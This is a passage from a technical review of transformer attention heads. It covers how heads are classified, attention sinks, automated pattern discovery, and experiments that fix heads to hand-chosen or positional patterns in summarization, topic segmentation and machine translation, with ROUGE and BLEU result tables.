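for a text of $T$ tokens with $k$ target positions. Xu measures it for six patterns, including the previous token, an earlier occurrence of the current token and the first token of the text, and assigns a head to its highest-scoring pattern if the ratio is at least 30. The bar is lower than it sounds. In Xu's 256-token texts, a head qualifies as a previous-token head with 12% of its attention on the previous token, where Clark and colleagues singled out heads with over 50%. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 1.5% would be enough. Xu also reports ratios in the millions, which the formula can't produce, because a weight of 1 in a 256-token text gives at most 255. Presumably the actual calculation divides by the average weight that the head gave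 to other positions. That would move the 12% to about 10%.

Using this method, Xu finds that 17–19% of heads in three models of 124 to 410 million parameters do identifiable specialised work, and suggests that this share stays constant as models grow. However, the count includes only the heads that ranked highest on a separate specialisation score (the top 30 of 144, or the top 80 of 384), so it could not have exceeded 21%. A different count, of heads whose score for one pattern was above random noise, gave 18% in two of these models but between 5% and 27% in three larger ones.

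Small changes to a predicate also matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* classifies the heads of several language models with two versions of a rule. One version checks for attention to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the other checks for attention to the token that followed that occurrence. The two versions agree on 86.9% of heads.

### What the search left out

Li and colleagues also saw heads that attend to separators and punctuation, but dropped them because none ranked in the top three in its layer. This fits with what Clark and colleagues found, though a gradient-based score was likely to rate such heads low anyway. Attention to separators may be useful even if the information it brings is not, since a head's weights must sum to 1 even when a token has nothing relevant to attend to.

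Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, tested this in the language model Mistral-7B. He calls tokens that absorb unneeded attention "sinks", and the main example is the first token of a text. In both layers he tested, the model did worse when he spread a head's attention to its sinks evenly over the 64 most recent tokens than when he removed the head entirely. This suggests that the matching-token mask may do some harm, because it doesn't let a repeated token read from a separator, so the token has to read from its own occurrences even when they don't help. Training might compensate by making the information from such tokens very weak.

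The search also left out important heads that nobody could describe, which Li and colleagues found in every layer. They left these heads for future work and suggested that they may carry out complex linguistic operations together with other heads. The gap is large, given how many heterogeneous matrices Kovaleva and colleagues counted. The selected patterns come from heads that are both important and simple, so they are a poor basis for judging how much of BERT's attention follows simple rules.

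### How much attention fits a named pattern

Oskin also measured this for Mistral-7B, using all 1,024 heads and 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks received about 60% of all attention. He sorted the remaining 40% by where the source token was.

| Source of the attention | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Tokens 2 to 64 places back | 37.2% |
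| Content words 65 or more places back | 18.4% |
| The token after an earlier occurrence of the current one | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |
| Function words 65 or more places back (no named operation) | 17.3% |

Every row except the last belongs to one of twelve named operations, which together account for 82.7% of non-sink attention, or about a third of all attention including sinks. The 82.7% overstates how well we can describe these heads, because two thirds of it falls under "2 to 64 places back" or "content words 65 or more places back". Those labels describe how far away a source is, but not why the head attends to it rather than its neighbours. The narrower patterns account for about 27% of non-sink attention.

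The matching-token pattern looks small in this model, where earlier occurrences of the current token get 1.5% of non-sink attention, about a fifth of what the current token itself gets. A matching predicate that counts a token's attention to itself could therefore easily pick out the wrong heads here. Attention to earlier occurrences can still matter despite its small share. Oskin selected 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences and tested a simple rule that predicts whatever followed the occurrence these heads attend to. Adding this rule to a basic word-statistics forecaster improved agreement with Mistral's own predictions more than adding any rule that ignored attention.

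Individual heads also mixed operations much more than their labels suggest. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of non-sink attention, and Oskin classed just one head of 1,024 as nearly pure. Xu saw the same kind of mixing in the Pythia models, where a head that mainly attended to the first token also had a strong second role. Mistral can't attend to later tokens and was run on novels, so these figures don't carry over directly to BERT summarizing news. They do suggest that training rarely produces a head that follows a single strict rule.

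### Automating the search

Li and colleagues expected that software could eventually take over the search for patterns by testing a list of ready-made rules, but they argued that people would find patterns nobody had thought to list. Recent projects try to find such patterns automatically.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, took 72 million attention matrices of 256 × 256 entries from StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They treated each matrix as a picture, hid half of it and trained a vision model to fill in the missing parts. They then used the vision model's summaries to group similar matrices. The groups included familiar diagonals and stripes, and also square-like structures that they had not seen in earlier work. The squares did not appear when they fed the models random tokens, so the squares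 are probably a response to real code. The method finds shapes but not the rules that produce them, so someone would have to work out the rule behind the squares before building a head around them.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, go straight to the rule. They show a language model a summary of a head's strongest attention weights and ask it to write a Python program that reproduces the matrix from the text alone. The language model gets one chance to revise the program after seeing where it did well and badly. For about $150, they obtained 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models. They score a program by its overlap with the real matrix,

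$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{ij}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

where $A$ is the real matrix and $\hat A$ the program's. The score is 1 for a perfect copy. Choosing the best program for each head from the whole collection, they reached an average of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B on simple children's stories. If the rows of both matrices sum to 1, an overlap of 69% means that the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place.

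Attention sinks make some heads easy to describe, and programs that mostly attend to the first token described many GPT-2 heads well. When Hayes and colleagues replaced up to about a quarter of TinyLlama's heads with programs, the result was no better than deleting the same heads. Programs fitted BERT's heads worst, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to BERT reading in both directions. The founding experiments with hand-chosen patterns relied on BERT, so they drew their rules from the kind of model in which rules seem to describe attention least well.

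A pattern that closely matches which tokens a head attends to also leaves out what makes the head respond. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that predict a head's output in GPT-2, such as "respond to 'then' if 'If' came earlier". The rules worked fairly well in the early layers, but later layers needed more rules and were described less well by them. In contrast, Hayes and colleagues found that attention matrices were generally harder to reproduce in GPT-2's early layers than in its later ones.

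## Do such heads help in summarization and topic segmentation?

Li and colleagues found their patterns in trained BERT models and tested them by training new models with and without the patterns. *Human Interpretation and Exploitation of Self-attention Patterns in Transformers* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) did this for summarization. The 2022 paper added topic segmentation and models in which every head follows a pattern. The patterns usually improved small models, and almost all of the gain came from the matching-token and intra-sentence heads.

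### Tasks, data and models

Li and colleagues started from BERTSum, a summarizer that Liu and Lapata (2019) introduced in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*. BERTSum places a special marker before every sentence. In the version that Li and colleagues trained, a small classifier scores each sentence using only the final vector of its marker, so any information the classifier uses about the sentence must reach the marker through attention.

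Summarization and topic segmentation each have two datasets, all of them in English:

- CNN/DM contains articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the bullet-point highlights that accompanied them as reference summaries. There are 287,226 articles for training and 11,490 for testing.
- NYT-50 contains New York Times articles whose summaries have at least 50 words, with 137,778 for training and 17,223 for testing.
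- WikiSection contains about 19,500 Wikipedia articles about cities. Their section headings show where topics change.
- Wiki-727K contains 727,000 Wikipedia articles on all subjects.

The summarizers take as input only the first 512 tokens of a CNN/DM article and the first 800 of a New York Times article. CNN articles average about 760 words, so the input leaves out the end of many of them.

Most of the small six-layer models start from random weights. One twelve-head version starts with BERT's embeddings but none of its trained layers.

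### Patterns in four heads

The table gives the results with four patterned heads per layer. The news scores are ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words.

| Heads per layer | Dataset | No patterns | Four patterned heads | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | CNN/DM | 40.50 | 41.42 | 0.92 |
| 8 | NYT-50 | 45.86 | 47.11 | 1.25 |
| 8 | WikiSection (F1) | 0.671 | 0.727 | 0.056 |
| 12 | CNN/DM | 40.53 | 41.58 | 1.05 |
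| 12 | NYT-50 | 46.07 | 46.84 | 0.77 |
| 12, BERT embeddings | CNN/DM | 40.74 | 41.49 | 0.75 |
| 12, BERT embeddings | NYT-50 | 46.07 | 47.02 | 0.95 |

The patterns helped in every row. They came from a model trained on CNN/DM, but the gains on NYT-50 are about as large, so the gains don't depend on features specific to one news collection. Having more heads doesn't explain the improvement, since going from eight learned heads to twelve added only 0.03 on CNN/DM.

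A gain of 0.92 in ROUGE-1 is small when converted to words. Reference summaries in CNN/DM average about 54 words, and three sentences of average length have about 67. At those lengths, a score of 40.50 means that about 24.5 words overlap with the reference, and 41.42 means about 25.1, so the patterned model matches roughly half a word more per summary.

The gain looks better when compared with what is achievable, because the four patterns closed half of the gap between the small model and BERTSum, which has twelve pretrained layers, on both CNN/DM and NYT-50. BERTSum scored 42.33 on CNN/DM when Li and colleagues retrained it, and 48.37 on NYT-50. Liu and Lapata found that taking the first three sentences of each CNN/DM article scores 40.42, so the small model without patterns had learned almost nothing of value beyond that. All these models are far from the ceiling, which Liu and Lapata put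 at 52.59 for CNN/DM by choosing sentences using the reference summary.

Li and colleagues also compared the patterns with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They tested two distilled versions of BERT, DistilBERT and TinyBERT, each with six layers of twelve heads, against their own patterned model of the same size, which starts with BERT's embeddings. On CNN/DM, the patterned model scored 41.49 using four one-line rules, about the same as TinyBERT (41.43) and above DistilBERT (40.36). On NYT-50, TinyBERT was clearly ahead with 47.76, against 47.02 for the patterned model and 45.49 for DistilBERT. Li and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT is better at connecting distant parts of an article because it learned to copy the outputs of BERT's layers as well as its attention. DistilBERT is a weak comparison here, since it scored below even the small model without patterns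 on both datasets.

### Patterns in every head

The eight-head model with patterns in every head scored 41.37 on CNN/DM, only 0.05 below the model with four patterned heads. On WikiSection its F1 was 0.714, compared with 0.727 for four patterned heads and 0.671 for none. So a model with rules on every head can beat one that is free to learn any pattern, though the rules are looser than they sound because they exempt unrepeated tokens.

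Using patterns in every head doesn't always give the best results, though. In the twelve-head model with BERT embeddings, F1 on Wiki-727K fell from 0.511 to 0.473 when all twelve heads followed patterns. This large drop is about two thirds the size of the gain from four patterned heads on WikiSection.

The amount of training data may be the reason. Wiki-727K has more than 40 times as many training articles as WikiSection, and heads may need that much text to learn better patterns than the hand-chosen ones. If so, hand-chosen patterns are most useful when data is scarce and should hurt performance as the amount of data grows. But the two datasets also differ in subject matter, so a proper test would train the same models on smaller and larger samples of one dataset.

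### Which patterns matter

Li and colleagues trained eight-head models with every combination of the patterns to find out which ones cause the gains. They counted the previous-token and next-token heads as one positional pattern. The remaining heads were learned, so the model with only the matching-token pattern still had seven learned heads per layer.

They evaluated the CNN/DM models with and without trigram blocking. The summarizer normally takes the highest-scoring sentences, but with blocking it skips any sentence that shares a trigram (a sequence of three words) with one it has already chosen. If the summary already contains "the prime minister", for example, the summarizer can't add another sentence with that phrase. This crude rule removes repetition, which is common in news. It raised the score of the model without patterns from 40.50 to 41.07 on CNN/DM, but lowered it from 45.86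 to 45.13 on NYT-50.

The table shows how much each combination changed the score.

| Patterns | CNN/DM, ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM with blocking, ROUGE-1 | WikiSection, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching-token | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.051 |
| Intra-sentence | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.000 |
| Positional | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.002 |
| Matching-token and intra-sentence | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.047 |
| Matching-token and positional | +0.07 | +0.46 | +0.050 |
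| Intra-sentence and positional | −0.01 | +0.27 | −0.004 |
| All | +0.92 | +0.86 | +0.056 |

In topic segmentation, the matching-token pattern accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On its own, it raised recall by 0.064 and precision by 0.035. This makes sense because when the same words appear before and after a point in the text, the topic probably hasn't changed there, and matching-token heads connect those words. Intra-sentence heads can't compare the text on the two sides of a possible boundary.

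The positional heads are the weak part of the design. On their own they lowered the score in all three columns. Adding them to the other two patterns raised the score by 0.08 on CNN/DM without blocking and by 0.02 with it, and Li and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The ablation tables give no spread across training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. Positional heads were among the important ones in the trained BERT models, but that did not make them useful in a small model trained from scratch. Six layers of learned heads may pick up neighbouring words easily enough without help.

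### Why two patterns work better together

The most surprising result in the table is for CNN/DM without blocking, where the matching-token pattern alone adds 0.03 and the intra-sentence pattern alone adds 0.05, but the two together add 0.84, about ten times the sum of their separate gains.

With trigram blocking, this effect disappears. The separate gains are then 0.67 and 0.20, which add up to 0.87, and the two patterns together gain 0.84. Blocking raised the score by 0.57 both for the model without patterns and for the model with both, but by 1.21 for the model with only matching-token heads. That model was apparently good at finding important sentences but chose several that repeated one another, which blocking removed. A news article tends to state its main point more than once, so a model that favours sentences with recurring words would tend to choose all the versions. Adding intra-sentence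 heads seems to have solved much the same problem within the model.

Li and colleagues instead suggest that the two patterns together let the model learn something like term frequency, a long-used measure that finds a document's important words by counting how often each occurs. A refined version, TF-IDF, also gives less weight to words that are common in all documents, such as "the". The matching-token heads would mark which words recur, and the intra-sentence heads would collect this information for each sentence, so that sentences with many recurring words score higher.

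It isn't obvious that matching-token heads can count, however. Attention weights sum to 1, so a word receives a weighted average of its own occurrences, and the total weight is the same whether there are two or twenty. Such a head could more easily show whether a word repeats at all, since the mask exempts words that occur only once. That would be a rough version of term frequency. Term frequency also doesn't explain why adding intra-sentence heads reduces repetition. If anything, a preference for sentences full of recurring words should increase it.

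The sentence markers suggest another mechanism, though this is an inference that Li and colleagues don't discuss. Liu's (2019) *PreSumm* code, which prepares articles for BERTSum, puts the same marker token before every sentence. Li and colleagues say they follow the same preprocessing, and their matching rule makes no exception for markers. In a matching-token head, each marker would therefore attend to all the sentence markers, including itself, and to nothing else.

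Together, the two patterns would then allow a comparison between sentences in two steps:

1. In one layer, the intra-sentence head lets each marker gather information from the words of its own sentence.
2. In the next layer, the matching-token head lets each marker read what the other markers gathered.

The model could then recognise that a sentence says the same thing as another one and score it lower. This requires both patterns, because the sentence heads give the markers more to compare and the matching-token heads give them a dedicated route to one another. Learned heads could in principle do both jobs, but the small models start from random weights and may not learn to do so.

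Liu and Lapata deliberately built something very similar by placing extra transformer layers on top of BERT. These layers take only the sentence markers as input, to capture features of the whole document, and using two such layers worked best. The marker explanation also fits WikiSection, where the model makes one boundary decision instead of ranking many sentences and the two patterns showed no joint effect.

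This doesn't prove that the markers are responsible. For instance, Li and colleagues' program might treat them separately. A simple experiment could settle the question by blocking attention between markers in the matching-token heads while leaving the rule unchanged for ordinary words. If the joint gain survives, it comes from the words, as the term-frequency explanation predicts, but if it disappears, much of the pattern's success in summarization comes from a formatting choice.

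### Adding patterns to a pretrained summarizer

Li and colleagues added four patterned heads to each layer of BERTSum itself through the projected attention layers (PALs) described earlier. The table compares ROUGE-1 scores with and without these heads.

| Model | CNN/DM | CNN/DM with blocking | NYT-50 | NYT-50 with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTSum | 42.33 | 42.97 | 48.37 | 47.58 |
| With PALs, no patterns | 42.34 | 42.96 | 48.56 | 47.78 |
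| With PALs and patterns | 42.58 | 43.07 | 48.74 | 48.25 |

The patterned version is the best in every column, but the margins are small. On CNN/DM the patterns add 0.24 without blocking, about a quarter of what they added to the small eight-head model, and 0.11 with it. On NYT-50 the patterns add 0.18, and the extra parameters alone had already added 0.19. With blocking, the gain from patterns on NYT-50 rises to 0.47. (The 2022 paper describes the effect of blocking the other way round, with larger gains on CNN/DM and smaller ones on NYT-50, which doesn't match these scores.)

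One would expect the smaller gains, since the patterns came from BERTSum's own heads. A model that already has matching-token heads benefits less from four more per layer, while a small model trained from scratch may never develop such heads.

Li and colleagues also estimated how important the added heads were, using the same gradient-based score they had used to find the patterns. Without patterns, BERTSum relied almost entirely on its original layers. With patterns, the added heads were about a hundred times as important. In a small model with twelve heads per layer, trained on NYT-50, the four patterned heads were more important than the learned heads in almost every layer. The most important head was the intra-sentence head in the last layer, which Li and colleagues say fits the design because the classifier reads the sentence markers right after that layer.

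These scores show that training made use of the patterned heads, which it could have ignored. They are a poor guide to how much the heads improve the summaries. On CNN/DM, importance rose a hundredfold while ROUGE-1 rose by 0.24. The scores are also estimates. For the original BERTSum, Li and colleagues compared them with the actual effect of removing each head and found a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two other estimates they tried reached 0.64 and 0.60.

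### How far the results reach

The experiments lack an important control in which the same models are trained with random masks that forbid equally many connections. Forbidding most connections might help a small model whatever the pattern, because it leaves less room to fit accidents of the training data. Li and colleagues' ablations compare their patterns only with one another and with learned heads. Restriction alone is unlikely to be what helps, since the positional heads are by far the most restrictive and they lowered the scores. But this evidence is indirect, because a random mask that lets each token attend to a few dozen others is quite different from a head that lets it attend to only one, and might do better.

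Another limitation is that the models that gained most were weak to begin with. Liu and Lapata analysed a six-layer summarizer that they had also trained from scratch. It mostly chose sentences from the beginning of the article, while BERTSum's choices were spread more like those of the best possible summaries. They also asked people to answer questions about 20 articles after reading only a summary. On CNN/DM, readers of the small model's summaries scored 37.8 out of 100, and readers of the article's first three sentences scored 42.5, even though the small model's ROUGE-1 score was 0.48 higher. BERTSum's readers scored 58.9. A gain of about one ROUGE point at this level may therefore leave summaries no more useful to readers, or even less useful. Li and colleagues evaluated their summaries with ROUGE and did not test them with readers in this way.

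The effect of these patterns also depends on the length of the text. When the input is a single sentence, the intra-sentence rule forbids nothing. In a short text, few words occur twice, so the matching-token rule exempts most tokens and its heads behave much like learned ones. News articles and Wikipedia pages are long enough for both rules to matter, so the results are weak evidence about tasks with short inputs, such as judging the sentiment of a message.

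The matching-token rule probably suits English better than many other languages. It requires identical tokens, so "photo" and "photos" don't match unless the tokenizer splits off the ending. English nouns have few forms, but a Finnish or Turkish noun can appear with a different ending in each sentence of an article. Depending on how the tokenizer splits such words, the rule could miss many repetitions and connect fragments of unrelated words.

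## How many heads can be fixed by position alone in machine translation?

Positional heads did little for the summarizers and topic segmenters, but they do much better in machine translation. Raganato and colleagues (2020) fixed every attention head in a translation encoder by position and lost about 0.4 BLEU on a mid-sized dataset. On small datasets, their fixed heads beat learned ones. In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), You, Sun and Iyyer also fixed heads in the decoder, and found one place where position alone is not enough.

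### Seven rules for the encoder

Earlier studies found that many learned encoder heads attend to a neighbouring token or to the end of the sentence. Raganato and colleagues turned these patterns into seven rules and assigned each rule to one head in every encoder layer. The eighth head in each layer and all decoder heads were still learned.

Three of the heads read a single token, which is the current, previous or next one. The other four spread their attention over many tokens, using the cubic weighting described earlier. For the left-context head, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

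$$\xi_{ij}=\frac{(j+1)^3}{\sum_{k=0}^{i-2}(k+1)^3}\quad\text{for } j\le i-2$$

where the first token has position 0. The table shows where the word "hung" reads from in the sentence "The old photo hung above the door".

| Fixed head | The | old | photo | hung | above | the | door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
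| Next token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left context | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right context | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Sentence end | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Sentence start | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The context heads spread their weight over more tokens in longer sentences. With 30 tokens available, the left-context head gives 12% of its weight to the nearest one and about 80% to the nearest ten. The last two rows would be the same for any word in the sentence, so those two heads compute the same summary for every token.

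### Results by amount of training data

Raganato and colleagues compared this encoder with an ordinary one with eight learned heads per layer, and with one that has only a single learned head per layer. The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers.

| Training sentences | Direction | Eight learned | Seven fixed, one learned | One learned | Effect of fixing seven |
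|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Korean–English | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 | +1.76 |
| 133,000 | Vietnamese–English | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 | +3.01 |
| 133,000 | English–Vietnamese | 29.85 | 31.05 | 28.67 | +1.20 |
| 159,000 | German–English | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 | +2.09 |
| 2.9 million | English–German | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 | −0.39 |
| 2.9 million | German–English | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 | −0.38 |
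| 11.5 million | English–German | 26.75 | 26.52 | 26.26 | −0.23 |
| 11.5 million | German–English | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 | −0.60 |

Fixing heads gives better results in all four rows with little data and worse results in all four rows with millions of sentences. Raganato and colleagues suggest that a small dataset may not be enough for a head to learn the simple patterns that are built into the fixed heads. The model with one learned head is the worst in every row, so having fewer heads to train isn't the only reason for the gains.

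The losses on large datasets are small. At 2.9 million sentences, neither loss is statistically significant, though the test accounts for random variation in the choice of test sentences but not in training. At 11.5 million sentences, Raganato and colleagues say that the fixed models do not degrade, which overstates the German–English result. But a model without the seven learned heads scores only 0.5 to 1.2 BLEU lower than one with them, and the fixed heads recover half to two thirds of that difference.

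Fixing the eighth head as well, so that it attended only to the last token of the sentence, hardly changed the scores. They were 24.64 for English–German and 30.56 for German–English at 2.9 million sentences, and 28.97 for Vietnamese–English. So all the encoder's heads can be fixed by position if the decoder has six layers.

Raganato and colleagues also tried rules that treat all pieces of a word as one unit. Neither version was clearly better.

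### Was the learned model a fair opponent?

A gain of 3 BLEU is large, but it depends on how good the learned model was. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, had already beaten the fixed heads with carefully tuned recurrent networks, an older design, scoring 33.60 on the same German–English data and 10.37 on the Korean–English data. The real German–English gap is probably wider, because Raganato and colleagues ignored capitalization when scoring and Sennrich and Zhang did not.

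Araabi and Monz (2020), in *Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, then tuned an ordinary transformer on about the same German–English data. Tuning raised its score from 32.1 with standard settings to 35.2, compared with 32.95 for the seven fixed heads. The best settings included four heads instead of eight, five layers instead of six, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Preprocessing differs between the two papers, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

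Small batches may have held back the learned model. Raganato and colleagues used three training adjustments for small datasets that Sennrich and Zhang had developed for recurrent networks, including a batch size of 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. Araabi and Monz found that transformers need large batches even when data is very scarce. The fixed-head model had the same small batches, so the comparison was fair, but neither model was at its best. None of these papers trained a fixed-head model with tuned settings, which would show whether fixed heads keep their advantage.

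### Which fixed heads the model relies on

To find out which heads matter, Raganato and colleagues disabled one head at a time in every encoder layer of the trained model and translated the test set again. The table shows the change in BLEU for the models trained on 2.9 million sentences.

| Disabled head | English–German, six decoder layers | German–English, six decoder layers | English–German, one decoder layer | German–English, one decoder layer |
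|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −3.05 | −3.26 | −5.72 | −5.21 |
| Left context | −1.42 | −2.85 | −4.73 | −5.20 |
| Next token | −2.08 | −1.36 | −1.80 | −1.98 |
| Learned head | −0.58 | −0.78 | −2.22 | −4.05 |
| Right context | −0.47 | −0.66 | −0.72 | −0.34 |

The other three heads changed the score by at most 0.3 in either direction. The current-token head is probably redundant, as it was in SparseBERT. The two sentence-edge heads give all tokens the same information, which may be why the model can do without them.

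In the Vietnamese models with six decoder layers, disabling the learned head changed BLEU by −0.18 in one translation direction and +0.36 in the other. The head had apparently learned almost nothing useful for translation from the 133,000 training sentences, which fits the idea that learned heads need more data than this.

Disabling a head in a finished model overstates how much the model needs it, because the rest of the model can't adjust. For English–German, disabling the learned head lowered BLEU by 0.58, but training a new model with a fixed head in its place did not lower it. Raganato and colleagues conclude that only the rules for adjacent and preceding tokens contribute much. Confirming this would require training models without the other rules.

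### Why a deep decoder hides the loss

The learned head matters much more when the decoder has one layer than when it has six. Raganato and colleagues infer that a stronger decoder can make up for what the encoder lacks.

The number of decoder layers could matter because of cross-attention, the heads through which the decoder reads the source sentence. Suppose a German sentence contains "Bank", which can mean a bank or a bench, and "Geld" (money) ten words later. If the encoder has already moved information from "Geld" to "Bank", the decoder needs to read only "Bank". If it hasn't, a six-layer decoder can read "Bank" in one layer and use that to find "Geld" in the next. A one-layer decoder has to select all its source words at once.

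In *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) removed the encoder entirely, so that a six-layer decoder read the raw word vectors of the source. Finnish–English BLEU fell from 18.9 to 15.9, and adding back one encoder layer recovered 1.7 of the 3 points. Without an encoder, the cross-attention spread its weight over more source tokens, which Tang and colleagues interpret as the decoder collecting context for itself. If removing the whole encoder lowers BLEU by about 3 points when the decoder is deep, changing where the encoder's heads read can't lower it very much.

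With a single decoder layer, fixing seven encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.70 for German–English, which is statistically significant, and by 0.29 for English–German, which is not. German–English was significantly worse in four of the six models with one decoder layer and between one and six encoder layers.

Shallow decoders matter in practice because they save a lot of time. A decoder runs again for every word it produces, while the encoder runs once per sentence. Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020) found in *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder* that twelve encoder layers with one decoder layer gave about the same BLEU as six of each, and were more than 2.5 times as fast when translating one sentence at a time. Fixing encoder heads is therefore riskiest in the kind of model people would build for speed, though twelve fixed layers might do better than six.

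### What suffers

BLEU can miss specific errors, so Raganato and colleagues also tested whether the model rates a correct translation as more probable than a slightly wrong one. In one such test, the German–English ContraWSD, the wrong translation uses the wrong sense of an ambiguous word.

| Encoder heads | Six decoder layers | One decoder layer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight learned | 0.831 | 0.804 |
| Seven fixed, one learned | 0.834 | 0.793 |
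| Seven fixed, learned head disabled | 0.816 | 0.761 |

A second test of word senses gave the same ranking. Choosing a sense often depends on a distant word, which the fixed heads reach only weakly, so it is reasonable that the model uses its learned head for this. But the evidence is limited, because disabling the learned head also lowers translation quality in general, and the result may partly reflect that. Raganato and colleagues don't report the test for a model with a fixed head disabled, or for the model trained with all eight heads fixed.

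They also say that long sentences benefit from learned heads, but in their experiments disabling the learned head lowers BLEU in almost every range of sentence lengths, not just for long sentences. You et al. found a roughly constant gap between fixed and learned heads at all lengths.

On subject-verb agreement, the encoder with seven fixed heads did as well as the learned one, even when the two words were far apart. You et al. fixed the decoder's heads too, and found that accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.8%, with a wider gap at longer distances. Accuracy at detecting that a translation had dropped the German word for "not" fell from 94.0% to 91.4%.

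### Gaussian heads in the encoder and decoder

You and colleagues used bell-shaped weights. A head centred on position $c$ gives token $j$ the weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(j-c)^2/2}$$

which is 0.40 for the central token, 0.24 for each of its neighbours and 0.05 one step further out. In the encoder, half of the heads centre on the previous token and half on the next. In the decoder, half centre on the previous token and half on the current one.

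Attending in both directions mattered more than the width of the bell curve. BLEU fell from 30.3 to 28.1 when the encoder's first and last layers had only heads centred on the previous token. Narrowing the curve to three tokens lowered BLEU by 0.1 to 0.2, and attending only to the central token, as three of Raganato and colleagues' heads do, lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0.

The next table shows the main results from You and colleagues. "Self-attention" means the heads that attend within the source sentence or within the translation so far.

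| Direction | Training sentences | All learned | Self-attention fixed | Everything fixed | Self-attention fixed, one learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 197,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| German–English | 197,000 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| English–Japanese | 223,000 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Japanese–English | 223,000 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
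| English–Romanian | 612,000 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Romanian–English | 612,000 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| English–German | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

You et al. describe fixed self-attention as almost equal to learned self-attention. That is fair for most of their results, but the loss is largest, at 1.2 BLEU, on the largest dataset. In Raganato et al.'s results, too, fixed heads compare better with learned ones the less data there is.

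The gains on small datasets are much smaller, though, at 0.3 and 0.4, and the Japanese scores fell. The gain of 0.3 is slightly inflated, because You and colleagues chose the arrangement of heads on the same sentences they report. A likely reason for the smaller gains is the size of the learned model. For these datasets, You and colleagues used four heads and five layers, the numbers Araabi and Monz found best for about 165,000 sentences. Raganato and colleagues used the standard eight heads and six layers, so part of their gain probably came from simplifying a model that was too big for its data.

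You et al. suspected that the feed-forward layers partly compensate for fixed heads. When they removed those layers from four-layer English–Romanian models, the model with learned attention lost 1.8 BLEU and the one with fixed attention lost 3.2. So fixing a head seems to do little harm partly because other components do more.

Fixing the heads also made the model only slightly faster, with 6% more sentences translated per second. Removing self-attention altogether would have increased speed by only 12%, because the feed-forward layers take most of the time.

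### Why cross-attention needs a learned head

Cross-attention is harder to fix by position because the source and the translation differ in length and word order. Weiqiu You and colleagues estimated the matching source position from the ratio of average lengths. For English–German, the average source has 28.5 tokens and the average translation has 29.6, a ratio of 0.96. When the decoder produces the 20th German token, its cross-attention heads therefore centre on English tokens 18, 19 and 20.

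Fixing cross-attention heads by position works only if the two languages put words in the same order. German often places a verb at the end of its clause, so the 20th German token may translate the 8th English one. A Gaussian head gives practically no weight to tokens ten or more positions from its center.

Fixing cross-attention as well left scores 5 to 10 BLEU below those of the learned models. Translation between English and Japanese, which have very different word orders, lost about half its BLEU, while English–French lost 12%. The datasets also differ in size, so word order may not fully explain the difference. The loss also grew with sentence length, as expected if small differences in position add up.

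Another reason fixing cross-attention is worse than fixing self-attention is that the decoder can access the source sentence only through cross-attention, whereas a token keeps its own vector whatever its self-attention heads attend to.

You et al. then removed all cross-attention except one learned head in the last decoder layer. On the six smaller datasets, this single head recovered 65% to 87% of what the fully fixed model had lost. On the two largest, it recovered only about a third. Spreading additional learned heads across decoder layers helped more than adding the same number to one layer, which fits the idea that a decoder benefits from reading the source in several steps.

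### What the 2020 experiments left open

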